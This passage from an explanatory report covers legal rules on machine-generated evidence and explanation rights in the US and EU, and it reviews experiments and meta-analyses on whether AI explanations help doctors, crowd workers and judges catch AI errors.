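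Rodríguez found that checking the answers is not enough. The warning to be careful is also of limited help to judges, because they still don't know how far a particular score might be wrong. Full disclosure would have given Loomis a stronger remedy without reducing accuracy, though he would not have benefited as much if the disclosed model had been a neural network.

### A proposed rule of evidence

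US federal courts admit expert testimony only if it meets Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the expert to have enough facts and apply reliable methods properly. If a party presents a machine's output without an expert, there may be nobody to question. The proposed Rule 707, whose text Law360 reports, would apply the same requirements to such output, except that of basic scientific instruments.

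The rule was not in force in late 2026. A committee published it for comment in August 2025, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, Williams (2026) reports the Justice Department's objection that Rule 702 already covers such evidence. In June 2026 the committee responsible for all federal court rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant, and that the evidence committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn.

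Rule 707 would not have helped most of the people in this section even if it had been in force. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to arrest warrants, bail or sentencing, where courts and police use face matches and risk scores most. State courts, which handle most criminal cases, have their own rules. If a case reaches trial, prosecutors can leave out the face match and instead present the witness who chose the photograph.

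### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union regulates these systems more directly. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. Tools that help officials assess the risk of reoffending on other grounds are legal but count as high-risk, as does most face recognition used to identify people at a distance. The Act also bans indiscriminately collecting face pictures from the internet to build a database, and allows police to scan faces live in public places only in narrow circumstances.

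Makers of high-risk systems have the same duties as makers of medical AI, and must design the systems so that people can oversee them. Two people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, unless national law exempts the police. When police use face recognition on recorded images, they may not make a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone based on the match alone. This rule is close to the Kentucky judge's position. Under the Act, these duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

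When an official or company uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, the Act also gives that person a right to an explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this right means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet, which would not explain its assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to know, in understandable terms, how the firm had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. If the firm claimed the details were a trade secret, it had to show them to a regulator or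 court, which would decide how much to disclose.

The court suggested that a firm could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This is a sensible standard for opaque models, because anyone with black-box access can meet it by rerunning the model with one detail changed. The standard is even easier to meet with a short list of rules. The 19-year-old man with no record would learn that the prediction would have been different if he had been 21.

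The ruling does not directly help defendants, however, because the GDPR doesn't cover police and criminal courts. A separate EU directive does cover them, but it gives people access to their data and no comparable right to the logic of a decision. The AI Act's right to an explanation is therefore more important for defendants. An explanation of the kind the court suggested would also help little after a false face match, since the person could learn only that a different face would have scored differently. To contest the match, they would need much the same things that Arteaga requested, starting with the photograph and the list of other candidates.

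## Experiments with people: whether explanations help users catch errors

Courts and lawmakers often count on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see COMPAS scores as long as they used them with care, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. This safeguard works only if reviewers reject wrong advice more often than correct advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice "overreliance", and explanations are supposed to reduce it by showing reviewers when the system is wrong.

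### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations helped 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states catch AI errors. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73%. Six more cases came with an AI model's ratings, and a random half of the participants also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

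Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

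The heat maps did not clearly help clinicians who used the biased models, since a difference of about two points could easily be chance. The biased models also hurt clinicians' performance much more than the accurate one improved it. If a hospital's model behaved like the biased ones for more than about a fifth of patients, and like the accurate one for the rest, clinicians without heat maps would do worse with it than with no AI. With heat maps, the limit would be about a third, though both estimates are rough.

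Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To detect the bias from this, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. A heat map that highlights the lungs is no easier to use. Pneumonia and heart failure both affect the lungs, so the map doesn't show whether the model's diagnosis is right.

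Heat maps may also add little when the AI is accurate. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, and the further rise to 88.5% with heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and one of those was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted heat maps. That is weak support for heat maps as a safeguard, because trusting a biased model more would make its bias more harmful.

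### A readable model with a visible flaw

Rudin's remedy is to replace black boxes with models that people can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether this helps users notice a model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see its formula, a weighted sum of two or eight features, while others saw only the predictions. The predictions were almost always the same across groups, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

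People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following them more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting its predicted price for an unusual apartment, compared with people who couldn't see it. The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by 700,000 dollars, which was far too much.

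Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload: the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, a random half of participants saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the model more, and those who saw the formula again did about as well as the others.

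Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, and people who understood the formula wrote down a higher number. The fourth experiment dropped this step, but among participants who weren't warned, those who saw the formula still did worse, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

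A warning is a simple fix, but the researchers already knew which apartments were strange enough to need one. Software can flag some inputs that differ from a model's training data. An X-ray with a hospital's usual metal token in the corner would not stand out in this way, even if the network relied on that token.

These results are compatible with Rudin's case for readable models. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and seeing that it would overprice bathrooms, much as doctors found the asthma rule by reading the pneumonia model. Readability helps someone who has time to examine a model before anyone uses it, but it seems to be much less help to someone working through one case after another.

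### When people and AI are equally good

In many early experiments, people did better with an AI that gave explanations than they did alone. This doesn't show that the explanations helped them judge the AI's advice. The AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have improved their results. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%.

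Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 crowd workers decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). They compared explanations with a simpler aid, a percentage showing the AI's confidence in its answer.

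On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either, at 89%. Those who also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either.

For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Average accuracy can hide this effect. Suppose an AI is right in 84% of cases, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 1 point in those cases but lower it by 5 points in the others. Overall accuracy rises by 0.04 points, even though people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

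On the book reviews, by contrast, people were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong if they saw explanations. Most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to rely on the AI less.

The LSAT explanations were short written arguments. One of the researchers condensed a preparation book's reasons for the right answers, then wrote an argument in the same tone for every wrong answer. So when the AI recommended a wrong answer, people saw a plausible case for it.

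Language models can produce fluent arguments for almost any answer. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people used a language model to answer questions with definite answers. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers if the model also gave sources, or if its explanation was inconsistent. Sources and inconsistencies give readers something to check, which a fluent argument alone may not.

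### Risk scores and defendants

Judges usually see a risk score as a number or a category, without an explanation. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) showed each of 554 crowd workers short profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss the trial or be arrested again if released. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score about as accurate as COMPAS.

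Participants who didn't see the risk score wrongly predicted a high risk (50% or more) for 17.7% of the defendants who went on to keep the terms of their release. The rate was 14.8% for participants who saw the score and 10.1% for the score alone. The score helped, but most participants would have done better to copy it. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on the 25 cases they each judged. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions did worse.

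Participants also used the risk score unevenly. When the score was higher than people's usual estimate, it shifted their predictions 25.9% more for Black defendants than for white defendants. Participants also set the risk above the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen attribute this second gap to participants double-counting features such as previous convictions, which the score had already taken into account. Testing the score alone for group fairness would miss both effects, because they arise only when people use the score.

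Green and Chen reported a second experiment later that year in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They tested different ways of presenting a score to 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. The table shows how far each method moved people from their unaided accuracy (0%) towards the accuracy of the score alone (100%).

| What people saw | Defendants | Loans |
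|---|---|---|
| The score | 46% | 68% |
| The score, after making their own estimate | 60% | 82% |
| The score, and the real outcome after each case | 1% | 33% |

Another group saw which features had raised or lowered the score, but this did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing the score alone. Making an estimate first worked best, as it had with the apartments. It also reduced the racial gap in the score's influence by 81.5% in cases where the score was higher than people's usual estimate.

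Telling participants the outcomes made their predictions worse. A defendant with a 30% risk either breaks the terms of release or doesn't, so the feedback was always yes or no. After the first case, many participants started predicting 0% or 100%, which greatly reduces accuracy when the real risk is somewhere in between.

### What the pooled results show

Single experiments can mislead, but meta-analyses, which combine many experiments, have found similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but explanations made no clear difference.

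*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had AI without explanations. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 0.09 standard deviations is less than one point. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

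These experiments may underestimate how much explanations help, because they rarely let people learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases and never told participants the right answers. When people using AI had explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 standard deviations better.

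That is a promising pattern, but the second figure comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Green and Chen did assign feedback at random, without explanations, and it lowered accuracy. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help when it is prompt and accurate, but courts often can't provide such feedback. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

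Explanations did help in some experiments. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make predictions themselves or delegate them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. But deciding whether to delegate a case is different from catching an error in the AI's answer. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit for remote diagnosis, but the experiment included only correct advice, so it couldn't show whether clinicians would have rejected incorrect advice.

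### From experiments to hospitals and courts

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence about what caused the differences among participants. The effects might still differ in size, or even direction, among judges and doctors at work.

Crowd workers are a poor substitute for judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) found that participants assessed most cases in under ten seconds. Judges' decisions also depend partly on matters unrelated to the chance of re-arrest, so a judge who departs from a score hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk.

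Real judges may also ignore a score instead of relying on it too much. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every pretrial decision. According to *Disparate Interactions*, the score recommended immediate release without a money payment for 90% of defendants. The share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

The evidence from Jabbour and colleagues is more relevant to hospitals, since the participants were clinicians who treat such patients. But they worked from written cases and couldn't examine a patient, order another test or ask a colleague. With those options, they might have caught more of the model's mistakes. On a busy ward, though, they might catch fewer, especially if the AI is usually right and they have stopped expecting errors.

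A trial in real use, such as the Swedish one on mammography, avoids these problems, but it doesn't show how often the radiologists corrected the system. A hospital that relies on its staff to catch the system's errors could measure this by giving them old cases with known diagnoses, attaching wrong advice to some, and counting how often they reject it. It would also need to attach correct advice to other cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected all advice would get a perfect score.
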